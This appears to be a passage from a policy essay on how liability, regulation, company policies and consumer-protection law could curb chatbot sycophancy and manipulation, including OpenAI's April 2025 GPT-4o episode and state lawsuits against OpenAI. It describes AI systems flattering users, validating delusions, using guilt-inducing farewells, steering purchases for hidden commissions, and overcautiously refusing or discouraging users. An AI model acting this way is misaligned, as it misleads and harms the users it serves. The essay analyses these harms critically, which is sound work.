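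Lawyers can combine small claims in a class action, but Shavell expects even class actions to cost more than the alternatives when pollution affects millions of people continuously and courts measure each victim's loss. The same is probably true when shoppers each bought different things after different conversations with an AI system.

To sue, people also have to know that something has harmed them. Shavell gives the example of exposure to an invisible, odourless substance that causes cancer, where the state may be a better enforcer than the victims. Flattery is similar because people often fail to notice it, and the man in the quarrel doesn't know that he might have a complaint.

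Someone who suspects that a chatbot harmed them may be unable to prove it. Suppose that 300 people in a million would develop a certain mental illness anyway, and a companion app makes another 100 ill. Because nobody can tell which 100, the probability that the app was responsible is 25% for each of the 400 patients. None of them can show that the app more likely than not caused their illness, so the company pays nothing. Shavell describes an alternative, proportional liability, under which each patient would recover 25% of their loss. The company would then pay the equivalent of full compensation for 100 people, which matches the harm it did. But a court would need to know the rates of illness with and without the app, and nobody has reliable figures for chatbots.

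### Raising damages when most victims don't sue

If companies often escape liability, a court can make up for it by raising the damages in the cases it does hear. Shavell's formula is

damages = harm / probability of having to pay

If only 1 harm in 100 leads to a judgment, damages must be 100 times the harm to deter fully.

Suppose the company could prevent the ten million shoppers' $200 million in losses by redesigning the agent for $30 million. The redesign would be worth doing. But if only 1 user in 100 wins a judgment, the company pays 100,000 people $20 each, or $2 million, and saves $28 million by leaving the agent as it is. If each successful user received $2,000 instead, the company would have to pay $200 million, so it would redesign the agent.

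Multiplying damages has practical problems. Courts would have to estimate the probability of a judgment, which is hard when most victims don't know they were harmed. Higher awards would also attract more lawsuits. If the prospect of $2,000 doubled the share of users who sued and won, the company would pay $400 million for $200 million of harm. A multiplier doesn't help if nobody sues, and a small company would go bankrupt long before it had paid the full amount.

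The formula also assumes that a company treats a small chance of a huge payment the same as a certain payment of the same average size. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that the certainty of punishment deters people much more than its severity does, and they suggest that investing in detection may deter more than increasing penalties. The main study they cite is about crime, so it may apply less to companies whose lawyers calculate expected costs. But managers who hope to leave the company before any lawsuit succeeds may think more like ordinary offenders.

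For harms that money can't repair, Shavell shows that it can be better for the company to pay victims only for their financial losses and also pay the state a fine. In the example of the quarrel, a fine could give the developer a reason to prevent such cases without a court having to put a price on the man's relationship with his sister.

### What each system costs to run

Liability costs nothing to administer until someone suffers harm, whereas regulators and companies spend money on compliance all the time. This makes liability cheaper for rare accidents. For frequent small harms, regulation is often cheaper, especially if inspectors can use random checks. Manipulative farewells suit inspection better than biased political summaries, which are much harder to detect.

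Who bears these costs also matters. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that developers initially pay for preventive measures and typically pass the cost on to their customers. Under liability, victims bear the loss first and then have to seek compensation, which can be slow and expensive. The bakery owner would struggle to pay a lawyer because she has lost her savings.

### Using both together

In Shavell's model, combining regulation with liability usually works better than using either alone. Liability alone is best only if someone always sues and companies can always pay in full. Regulation alone is enough if lawsuits are so unlikely, or companies so poor, that liability adds nothing. With both in place, the regulator can set a lower standard than it would alone, because the fear of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to do more than the standard requires.

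For chatbots, this might mean a statute requiring a few basic precautions, together with liability for serious losses. A company that passed the required tests could still be liable if it knew its product was unusually dangerous.

### What the theory leaves out

Shavell's basic model treats the risk as fixed, but developers replace their chatbots every few months. A statute may cover a technique that companies have already abandoned, and a court may rule on a chatbot that nobody uses any more. Company policy has an advantage here because it can change faster.

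Curl and Rozenshtein observe that acting after a harm lets society learn from it, whereas acting beforehand requires predictions that may be wrong, particularly for a technology with so many uses. They favour prevention for harms that nobody can undo, such as election interference. Voters can't take back their votes after an election, whereas an app's owner can quickly remove a manipulative farewell message.

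Besides costing money, precautions such as instructing a chatbot to put accuracy first can make it colder. A company that feared lawsuits might go further and have its chatbot refuse to discuss business plans or family quarrels at all. Users would lose useful advice, but they would rarely sue over it. If an overcautious assistant talked a woman out of opening a bakery that would have succeeded, she would probably not sue, because she would never find out that the advice was wrong. Lawsuits therefore push companies to avoid harmful encouragement but do little to stop their chatbots from discouraging users needlessly.

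*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) argues that mistakes by courts make lawsuits unpredictable, which discourages companies from entering a market and from innovating. It proposes that the state set safety standards in advance and that companies that comply face less liability, or sometimes none. A chatbot company would then know how warm it could safely make its chatbot. But if companies can train their models to pass a sycophancy test without making them more candid, complete immunity for those that pass would leave users less protected than before.

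In Shavell's theory, a company policy is the care that a company chooses to take, not a separate category. Without any law, the company's main reason to take care is the fear of losing customers. Sunstein expects competition to limit manipulation in markets that work well, but he thinks people's biases and lack of information prevent this in at least some markets. The chatbot market may be one of them, since many users prefer the flattering version. Competition also doesn't protect people who aren't customers, like the sister in the quarrel.

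When customers like a harmful product, a company that improves it alone may lose some of them to rivals. A rule that binds every company removes this disadvantage. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that rules binding only established companies can drive business to less scrupulous ones, so enforcement has to reach small and foreign firms too. Sometimes customers make an informed choice to be flattered, and then the argument from consent applies and there may be nothing to correct.

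### Criteria for comparing the instruments

These arguments suggest seven questions to ask about any instrument:

- Does it target conduct that costs people money, time, health or relationships, or would it also catch harmless influence?
- Would victims notice the harm, be able to prove its cause and lose enough to sue, and could the company pay them?
- Does it make whoever knows most about the risk act on that knowledge or disclose it?
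- Can an outsider check compliance cheaply, without having to establish what anyone intended?
- How much useful candour or warmth would companies give up in order to comply?
- Would customers leave a company that ignored the problem, or do they prefer the harmful product?
- How quickly can someone correct the rule when the technology changes, and can people recover what they have lost by then?

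## What company policies can and cannot do

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had already published rules against sycophancy in its models. Several large AI developers now have written rules against flattery or manipulation, but how well these protect people depends on whom the rules apply to and whether the company still follows them when that would mean losing users.

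### Usage policies, model specifications and safety frameworks

A usage policy binds customers. Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, for example, sets requirements that every customer of its AI services must follow in good faith. A firm that builds a companion app on another company's model normally accepts similar terms, and the model's developer can cut off the firm's access for breaking them.

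A model specification describes how a developer wants its model to behave. The best known is OpenAI's Model Spec, which covers how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts and respect users' freedom. OpenAI describes it as a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*. Anthropic calls its equivalent a constitution. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the constitution's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior" through training. Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, objects to what the constitution teaches Claude about its own possible consciousness, so he has no reason to exaggerate Anthropic's control over its model. But a specification only states the developer's aims, and a model can still have habits after training that its developer told it to avoid.

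In a safety framework, a company names dangerous abilities, tests its models for them, and commits to putting safeguards in place before it releases a model that has them. Most of these are abilities that could lead to catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

### The rules on flattery, dependence and manipulation

Under OpenAI's rules on flattery, which Georgetown Law reproduces in part, the assistant's factual answers should not change with how a user phrases the question. When users ask for criticism of their work, the assistant should be "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on users' real-world ties, which discourages answers that could lead to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

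Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, also tells Claude not to flatter people or optimise for engagement or reliance. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions only if the appeal is accurate and relevant, which is close to Noggle's idea that emotions should fit the facts. Anthropic adds a test that is closer to Susser and colleagues' definition: if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Businesses that build on Claude can change much of its behaviour, but they cannot have it use false urgency or exploit emotions against users' interests.

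Microsoft's *Responsible AI* warns the company's product designers against sycophantic language and false familiarity, and tells them not to suggest that an AI system has emotions or social bonds. A companion that followed this advice could not tell the man in the goodbye case that it would miss him.

In September 2026 Microsoft also published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for MAI, its own family of models. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*) and mainly concerns human control. In an interview in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Suleyman calls the draft a constitution of sorts for future models.

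*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) explains that the draft ranks the code itself first, then the policies of the "operator" (the firm that builds a product on the model), then the user's preferences. A model must not complete a task if doing so would meaningfully violate the code. If the final code forbade guilt-inducing farewells, an MAI model should refuse an app maker's instruction to use them.

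Microsoft's code applies only to MAI models. Microsoft also hosts other developers' models, so the same app could run on a model the code doesn't cover. When Microsoft published the draft, it was not yet using it in training. It describes the draft as a "north star", not a guarantee of how its models perform today. Microsoft intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

Usage policies deal mainly with customers who manipulate other people. Since October 2025, OpenAI's policy has prohibited using its services to manipulate or deceive people or exploit their vulnerabilities, and it bans political campaigning. The policy would cover a campaign that ordered the slanted answers in the voter's case, but not a slant that came from OpenAI's own training, because a usage policy binds the customer and not the developer.

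Safety frameworks come closest to a legal rule because they can stop a release. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the framework's threshold for manipulation if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and so could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Before releasing such a model, Google DeepMind reviews whether its safeguards are adequate.

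None of the five cases is close to this threshold. Many small losses could add up to severe harm, but Google DeepMind treats manipulation as misuse, in which somebody uses the model's persuasive ability against others, and nobody misused the assistant that praised the bakery.

By contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that it would test for before a release under its Preparedness Framework. The first version, from 2023, had listed persuasion as one of four such risks. Georgetown Law points out that OpenAI made this change on 15 April 2025, ten days before it finished releasing the flattering update. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec, its ban on political campaigning, and its investigations of influence operations.

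The old category would probably not have stopped the April update, although the timing looks bad. The category covered a model's ability to change people's minds, while the problem with the update was that the model agreed with them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The fullest account of the episode is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had already updated GPT-4o, a widely used model in ChatGPT, several times. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including new ways of using people's feedback, the chatbot's memory of its users, and more recent data.

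One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several such signals, including whether they are correct, fit the Model Spec and appeal to users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

This can happen without anyone rewarding flattery on purpose. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. With only the main signal, training favours candour. If the company gives the main signal 60% of the weight and the thumbs signal 40%, the candid answer gains 0.18 points from the first and loses 0.20 from the second, so training slightly favours flattery. In preference training, a small advantage can be enough to change most of a model's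 answers.

OpenAI then ran its usual checks, and the automated test results generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off but did not identify sycophancy as the problem. Employees had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance, yet no test in the release process measured either. The safety tests that could block a release checked mostly for direct harm by malicious users.

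OpenAI released the update despite its testers' unease because the users who had tried it liked it. The company later called this decision "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. In examples collected by Georgetown Law, ChatGPT praised a business idea for literal "shit on a stick" and told a user who had stopped taking medication and heard radio signals through the walls, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". OpenAI described the model as validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

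By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first explained the model's sycophancy in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised better training and more ways for users to test models before release. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* dismissed this explanation as "paper thin". Willison (2025), a software developer, had also found it thin, but he praised OpenAI's longer follow-up and compared it to a good report on a service outage.

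In the longer account OpenAI made more specific promises:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even if users liked the model.
- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the release process.
- Testers' impressions would count for more, and some users could opt in to try models early.
- The company would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

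OpenAI's account is unusually frank, but almost everything outsiders know about the causes comes from the company. In July 2025 Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

### Where private rules work better than law

OpenAI reduced the flattery within about two days of finishing the release and removed the update within about four. No legislature or court could have acted that quickly. A company can also adjust its rules in response to small changes in a model, and if it finds it has made its chatbot too cold, it can correct that just as fast.

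A company can also write rules that would be too vague to work as law. If a statute required chatbots to act as "a firm sounding board," judges would have to decide how firm. A developer can instead show its model thousands of examples and adjust the training until the answers seem right. In the quarrel case, Anthropic or OpenAI can train a model to ask for the sister's side of the story, but no court would want to rule on whether an assistant should have asked.

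The developer also has the best evidence. Only OpenAI could see how the reward signals had changed, compare the new model with the old one on real users, and restore the old one. A regulator would at best have received some of this information later.

The April episode partly undermines the argument from speed, though. OpenAI acted quickly because the flattery was absurd enough for users to post it online. Georgetown Law warns that later models may flatter more skilfully, and experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that people often don't notice flattery. If the update had only made ChatGPT a little more encouraging about business plans, the company might have kept it and counted users' approval as a success.

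### Revenue, revisions and injured users

The usual objection to relying on company policy is commercial. Meyer (2026), in *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable*, doubts that a company will voluntarily reduce sycophancy if doing so threatens its growth. Meyer, formerly chief technologist at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, also helped write Georgetown Law's July 2025 brief, so the two works are not independent criticisms.

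OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it judges ChatGPT by whether people leave having done what they came for, not by time spent or clicks. A company that charges a monthly subscription can also profit from users who get good advice and leave quickly. But in its account of the April update, OpenAI listed usage patterns among the measures in its A/B tests, alongside users' ratings and their choices between two answers. A woman who has just been told that her bakery plan is bold will probably press thumbs up, and nobody will ask her to rate the advice again if the bakery closes.

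Users also defend models they like. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many complained that the new model was cold. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users and promised to make GPT-5 warmer. It did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026. This shows how quickly users' complaints can change a company's plans, though not that OpenAI gave in to a demand for flattery, since warmth and flattery are different.

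Companies can revise their rules as easily as they write them. OpenAI needed nobody's permission to drop persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. In another example, which Meyer takes from *New Yorker* reporting, OpenAI pledged in 2023 to give a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, but the team reportedly got between 1% and 2% and no longer exists. A public promise may have some legal force, because consumer-protection law can treat a false one as deceptive, but the company can usually withdraw it for the future.

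Company policies also differ. In October 2025, Suleyman said Microsoft would not offer erotic chatbots and called them "very dangerous", while OpenAI was planning erotic features and xAI had already moved in that direction (Rogelberg, 2025, *After Microsoft invested $13 billion into OpenAI, its AI chief is slamming*). People who want a feature that one company refuses to offer can go to another. This may be good when the feature is harmless and the company is merely cautious, but it limits what one responsible company can achieve.

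Finally, a company policy gives an injured user no remedy. OpenAI took responsibility for the April update, but Meyer complains that it explained itself on a blog instead of telling the people affected. She compares this with Flo, a period-tracking app that passed users' health details to companies such as Facebook. The US government made Flo admit this to its users in a notice and tell them how to get in touch. OpenAI could presumably work out which conversations had used the withdrawn model. Someone who had resigned on the model's advice that weekend might have reconsidered after a similar notice.

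### Did sycophancy decline afterwards?

OpenAI has started measuring sycophancy. In the documentation for GPT-5, it reported that, compared with the latest version of GPT-4o, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. In October 2025 it reported that a further update had reduced unsatisfactory answers by 65–80% across several kinds of sensitive conversation, and it added emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models.

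OpenAI chose the measures and assessed its own performance against them. Georgetown Law's *What Would It Take for AI Companies to Reduce AI Sycophancy Risks?* (2025) criticises the October figures because the company didn't explain why they covered some mental health problems but not others, such as substance abuse. OpenAI also warned that "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones", so later figures may not show whether things have improved.

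Results from outside tests are more mixed. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, OpenAI's models were among those that rarely reversed their advice to please the user. But in Pulipaka and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra was far more sycophantic with an ordinary prompt than with one that put accuracy first. That gap suggests companies partly choose how much flattery users get, though they may have a decent reason to prefer the warmer version.

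*SpecEval* (2025) tests more generally whether models follow their makers' specifications. It splits a specification into separate statements, generates prompts to test each one, and uses AI models to judge whether the answers comply. It found gaps in compliance of up to 20% across 16 models from six developers. One of its checks uses the developer's own model as the judge. If that model finds that an answer broke the rules, the company can hardly argue that an outsider misread them, although two models from the same developer may miss the same violations.

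### What would make a policy credible

A credible policy would let outsiders find out when the company had broken it. "Don't be sycophantic" is too vague for that. A developer could instead promise not to release any model that reverses its advice to please the user in more than 5% of cases on a named test. It would have to choose the limit before seeing the results. Otherwise, it could set the limit just above its new model's score. After release, it would publish the result even if the model had passed easily.

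Georgetown Law recommends that companies publish such tests before a release and document who approved it. For the April update, that record would have shown who decided that users' approval outweighed testers' doubts. Georgetown Law also recommends that companies separate decisions about safety from decisions about revenue, and stop rewarding executives for features that keep users by flattering them. It acknowledges that companies are unlikely to do all this voluntarily, because these measures may conflict with how they make money.

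Outside audits would help most with information that tests can't reveal. Anyone can test whether a chatbot praises a weak business plan, but only someone with access to the company's records can see whether the company rewarded agreement in training or released a more flattering version because people used it more. Georgetown Law would prefer government agencies to conduct the audits, or at least be able to review them. An auditor the company chooses and pays has some reason to be lenient.

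Companies already publish voluntary reports on how they manage AI risks. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes new policies for sensitive conversations between people and AI systems and an alliance with 18 universities that test its systems from outside. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* entry, part of an international scheme for voluntary reporting, explains how it classifies and manages risks. Such reports help readers understand how a company organises this work. To judge whether it succeeds, readers would also need to know how often the company's models flatter or manipulate people, measured the same way every year.

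A public log of incidents would take comparatively little work. A company would record what went wrong, when it noticed and what it changed. OpenAI's account of its April 2025 sycophancy problem comes close to what a good entry would contain. But the company wrote it after a public embarrassment, and it might be less willing to disclose a problem that only its own staff had noticed.

### The business plan and the goodbye

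Company policy works fairly well in the business plan case. OpenAI's rule about criticism describes almost exactly what the assistant should have done, and the developer is the one that can train it to do so. Outsiders can check whether the assistant follows the rule by submitting plans with obvious flaws and varying how hopeful the user sounds. More candour need not make the assistant much colder, and a company that finds a problem can fix it for everyone within days.

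Releasing a better model next month won't recover the $60,000 lost by the woman who signed the lease. Market pressure won't help future customers much either, because they may never connect a failed business with a chatbot's praise. A developer that takes its own specification seriously would probably prevent many such losses, but the policy gives a careless developer little reason to change.

The goodbye is a much harder case for company policy because the app's maker earns more when the man stays and would have to write and enforce a rule that reduces its own revenue. Some firms don't use manipulative farewells, and De Freitas and colleagues' study found none from Flourish. But leaving the matter to each company protects only the users who happen to choose one of those firms' apps.

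The developer of the underlying model could do more. It could forbid such farewells in its usage policy, train its model to refuse to write them, and cut off apps that got around this. Its income doesn't depend as directly on keeping one man up late, although it may also earn more from longer conversations. Checking whether apps comply would be easy. But an app that lost access could switch to a model whose developer allows the practice, or run a freely downloadable one on its own computers, where no developer could cut it off.

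## Deceptive and unfair practices under consumer-protection law

Consumer-protection law still applies to an app maker that switches models to escape one developer's rules. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in most kinds of business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and every state has a similar statute, usually enforced by the attorney general. These laws are general enough to cover chatbots without mentioning them, and the privacy group EPIC writes in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that "no law has an AI exemption".

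The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company meant to mislead or exploit customers, a requirement that would defeat most prosecutions. It can also act when no customer would sue, which helps with harms people don't notice.

### The test for deception

The FTC explained in a 1983 policy statement that deception has three elements:

- The company makes a representation, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead people. Its words can be literally true, like the "just $199" air ticket, and the FTC doesn't need to find a customer who fell for them.
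- The practice would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. If a company targets a particular group, such as children or people who are ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.
- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people decide about a product.

State law is often very close to this. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI quotes the state's Supreme Court, which defines a deceptive act as one "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to that consumer's detriment.

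### The test for unfairness

A practice can be unfair even if it misleads nobody. Since 1994 the federal statute has required the FTC to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Substantial injury usually means lost money or damaged health. A small loss counts if it affects many people, but the FTC said in 1980 that emotional harm alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. Substantial injury would therefore be hard to show in the quarrel case, where the man lost contact with his sister but did not lose any money.

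Some states use an older and looser test. In Florida, a practice is unfair if it conflicts with settled public policy and is also "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers". The Attorney General relies on this wording and also argues that OpenAI's conduct meets the stricter three-part test. Under the looser test, judges can more easily condemn manipulation whose harm is hard to measure, but companies have less warning of what they must avoid.

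### The shopping agent

The hidden commission is probably a deceptive omission, because a reasonable shopper would assume that her shopping agent was choosing on her behalf. The commission is material because many people would check a $300 recommendation more carefully if they knew about it. Disclosing it in the operator's terms of service may not be enough, because the FTC has long held that fine print doesn't cure a misleading impression. In its guidance on endorsements, the FTC also expects anyone with a financial link to a brand to disclose it clearly.

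A promise of impartiality would make the case stronger. Iowa's attorney general has accused ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, of promising objective advice while secretly pushing an agenda, according to the attorney general's *Newsroom*. An operator that advertised "unbiased recommendations" and took commissions would be open to the same accusation.

Disclosing the commission would mostly answer the deception claim, but the agent could still use what the woman had said about her skin. Using those remarks to sell to her is better treated as unfairness. Her $300 is a modest loss, but the same tactic used on thousands of customers would cause substantial injury. The operator would argue that she could have avoided the loss by saying no. But under the FTC's 1980 statement, a seller may act unfairly by taking advantage of an obstacle to free decision-making, and she had no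 way of knowing that a remark from months earlier had shaped the recommendation. Personalised shopping has real benefits, such as an agent remembering her shoe size, but they don't depend on exploiting her insecurities.

Penalties can also deter companies when few customers would sue over $300. Florida allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Suppose the agent sold 5,000 courses of the cream in Florida for $1.5 million. If a court counted each sale as a wilful violation, the maximum penalty would be $50 million. A court could impose much less or count the violations differently, but the company would risk a penalty even if most customers never noticed what happened.

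### The business plan, and whether praise is mere opinion

The company's obvious defence in the business plan case is that "bold and well thought out" is an opinion. Consumer law generally tolerates puffery, meaning vague praise that nobody takes literally, such as a café's claim to serve the best coffee in town. But under the FTC's 1983 statement, an opinion can be deceptive, for example when the speaker doesn't honestly hold it or misrepresents its basis, or when people reasonably take it to imply a fact.

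A court could hardly establish whether the assistant honestly held its opinion, but it could more easily examine the basis for that opinion. The bakery owner pasted in her figures and asked for a review, so she could reasonably take the answer to mean that the assistant had checked them and found no serious problem. The café owner's praise for her own coffee is different because the strangers who hear it know she wants to sell it. Tests could show whether the assistant gives the same praise to plans whose figures don't work.

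A harder objection is that deception law mainly concerns what companies tell people about their products, and here the misleading statement was about the customer's own plan. An attorney general might do better to start with the advertising. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office, one OpenAI campaign showed ChatGPT helping a family tamale business with pricing and other tasks, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promoted GPT-5 as "a team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The office alleges that the company's advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. If a company sells an assistant as a business adviser and knows that it tends to praise weak plans, failing to disclose that tendency could be deceptive.

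A general warning that the assistant "can make mistakes" would help the company, but perhaps not enough. People who read it will expect occasional errors in either direction, and it doesn't tell them that the errors tend to match what they hope to hear.

Unfairness is a weaker claim here. The $60,000 loss is clearly substantial, but the company would argue that the woman could have avoided it by showing the plan to an accountant. It could also cite *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* as evidence that such assistants help people overall. The attorney general would reply that the practice at issue is the flattery, not the whole assistant, and that Pulipaka and colleagues sharply reduced flattery while keeping most of the warmth.

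### How a public promise becomes enforceable

A company's broken promise about a product can be deceptive even if the promise never appeared in a contract. The FTC's case against Flo, the period-tracking app, rested on the app's promise to keep users' health data private. The FTC normally has to show only that a promise was likely to mislead reasonable people about something that mattered to them, whereas a customer who sues over a broken promise often has to show that she relied on it.

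The penalties can be large. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties on Meta under the state's Unfair Practices Act. The state argued that Meta told the public its platforms were safe for children when it knew they weren't. In August 2026 a judge ordered a further $567 million in relief.

Consumer-protection law is easiest to enforce against specific claims. "We care about safety" is close to puffery, but Florida's complaint also challenges OpenAI's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", which a court can compare with how the product works. The state also accuses OpenAI of falsely claiming that it tests ChatGPT adequately. It alleges that the company moved up GPT-4o's launch to beat Google by a day and replaced months of safety testing with a one-week evaluation. A company's internal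 schedules and emails can therefore become evidence that its public statements were false.

This gives some legal force to company policies against flattery. OpenAI's published aim that its assistant should be "a firm sounding board" is probably too vague to enforce on its own, and Microsoft described its draft code as a "north star" rather than a guarantee. A numerical limit would be easier to enforce. If a developer promised that its model reverses its advice to please users in at most 5% of test cases, and its own results showed 12%, the promise would be false on a point many customers care about.

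Companies can protect themselves from deception claims by promising less. A developer that publishes no rules against sycophancy makes fewer statements that could be proved false, although it may well do more harm. Regulators can partly correct this by treating silence about a known danger as a deceptive omission, or the danger itself as unfair.

### The letter of December 2025

Forty-two attorneys general of US states and territories wrote to 13 companies on 9 December 2025 to demand action on "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Character Technologies and Replika.

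They define sycophancy as when a model "single-mindedly pursues human approval", for instance by exploiting quirks in the people who rate its answers instead of improving the answers. Their examples include excessive flattery, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions "in ways that were not intended". Much of this wording comes from OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update, so it is hard for OpenAI to dispute. "Single-mindedly" is too strong, though, because the assistants in Sharma and colleagues' research pursued both approval and accuracy.

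A "delusional output" is one that is false or likely to mislead the user, including one that makes the system seem human. The definition is very broad, covering both a wrong date and an AI companion's claim that it will miss someone.

The attorneys general rely on four duties in state law: to warn users of risks, to avoid marketing defective products, to refrain from unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practices, and to protect children's privacy online. They argue that training on human ratings is known to favour agreement over truth, and that sycophancy is a dark pattern, meaning a design that subverts or impairs people's autonomy. They add that some outputs may break criminal laws, such as those against encouraging crimes or giving mental-health advice without a licence.

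They asked the companies to commit to 16 changes by 16 January 2026:

1. Adopt policies on sycophantic and delusional outputs, and train the people who rate answers to follow them.
2. Test models for harmful outputs of both kinds before release.
3. Recall a product if the company can't stop dangerous outputs.
4. Show a permanent warning on the screen where users type.
5. Adopt policies to reduce dark patterns.
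6. Separate decisions about safety from decisions about revenue.
7. Make named executives responsible, and link staff and leadership performance measures to safety.
8. Allow independent audits that regulators can review, child-safety assessments, and outside testing before release.
9. Publish timelines for detecting and responding to problems, log incidents publicly, and report statistics on complaints.
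10. Notify users directly if they may have received harmful outputs.
11. Report publicly on datasets and on areas where models may be biased, sycophantic or delusional.
12. Commit to publishing safety test results before each release.
13. Protect employees and contractors who raise concerns, and give users a working complaints channel.
14. Prevent illegal outputs on children's accounts, such as those that encourage drug use, violence or self-harm.
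15. Publish rules on when the company will report worrying conversations to mental-health professionals, the police or parents.
16. Adapt conversations to the user's age.

Many of these match what Georgetown Law had recommended that summer. The tenth is the kind of notice Meyer wanted OpenAI to send after the April 2025 update. The fourth is less promising, because labelling advice as coming from AI did not weaken its influence in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, and people can easily stop noticing a warning that is always on the screen.

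The attorneys general did not say how much sycophancy is too much, and a company would not break the law just by refusing their demands. But a company that has received such a letter can hardly claim later that it had no reason to know about the danger, and in a state like Florida, having reason to know can make a violation wilful. The signatories included the attorneys general of Florida, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and West Virginia, all of whom sued OpenAI within a year.

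### Florida's complaint

Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. Its complaint names several OpenAI companies and Altman personally, and it has ten counts. Four rely on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act:

- unfair and immoral practices
- unconscionable practices, which the state says include take-it-or-leave-it terms that give users no real chance to understand the product
- deceptive practices
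- unfair collection of children's data, with a federal privacy law as the standard

The other six are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Only the misrepresentation count leaves Altman out.

The state calls sycophancy a "design feature" that OpenAI built to manipulate users into longer conversations, which give the company more training data and lead people to buy subscriptions. Its main example is Allan Brooks, who never completed high school. Over several weeks, ChatGPT convinced him that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. When he asked whether ChatGPT was only role-playing, it told him it wasn't. It also told him that he needed a paid subscription to develop the theory, and he bought one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later examined the conversations and found that ChatGPT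 agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

This is a good example for consumer law because the flattery led directly to a purchase. Some of the other evidence is weaker. The state cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no", but this ratio doesn't show how often "yes" was the wrong answer.

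The claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter people is also harder to prove than the state suggests. OpenAI's account and most of the research suggest that the flattery is a side effect of training on people's ratings. But the state may not need to prove intent, because deception and unfairness don't depend on it. It could argue that OpenAI knew about the side effect and failed to warn people. None of the complaint's lists of unlawful practices mentions sycophancy by name, and the closest entry is "features that promote compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use".

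Those lists do include an allegation that matters for the goodbye case. Florida claims that ChatGPT falsely represents itself as having human characteristics through first-person pronouns and emotive language. Taken literally, this would make almost every chatbot deceptive, because almost all use the word "I". A court could reject the claim about pronouns and still find it deceptive for a companion chatbot to tell a lonely man that it will miss him.

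No court has yet decided whether Florida's allegations are true. The defendants moved the case to federal court, but a federal judge returned it to state court in September 2026 (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent safeguards and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The court does not appear to have ruled on the request yet. Stopping the development of new models would go far beyond correcting false claims and could delay models that flatter people less.

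### The eight suits of October 2026

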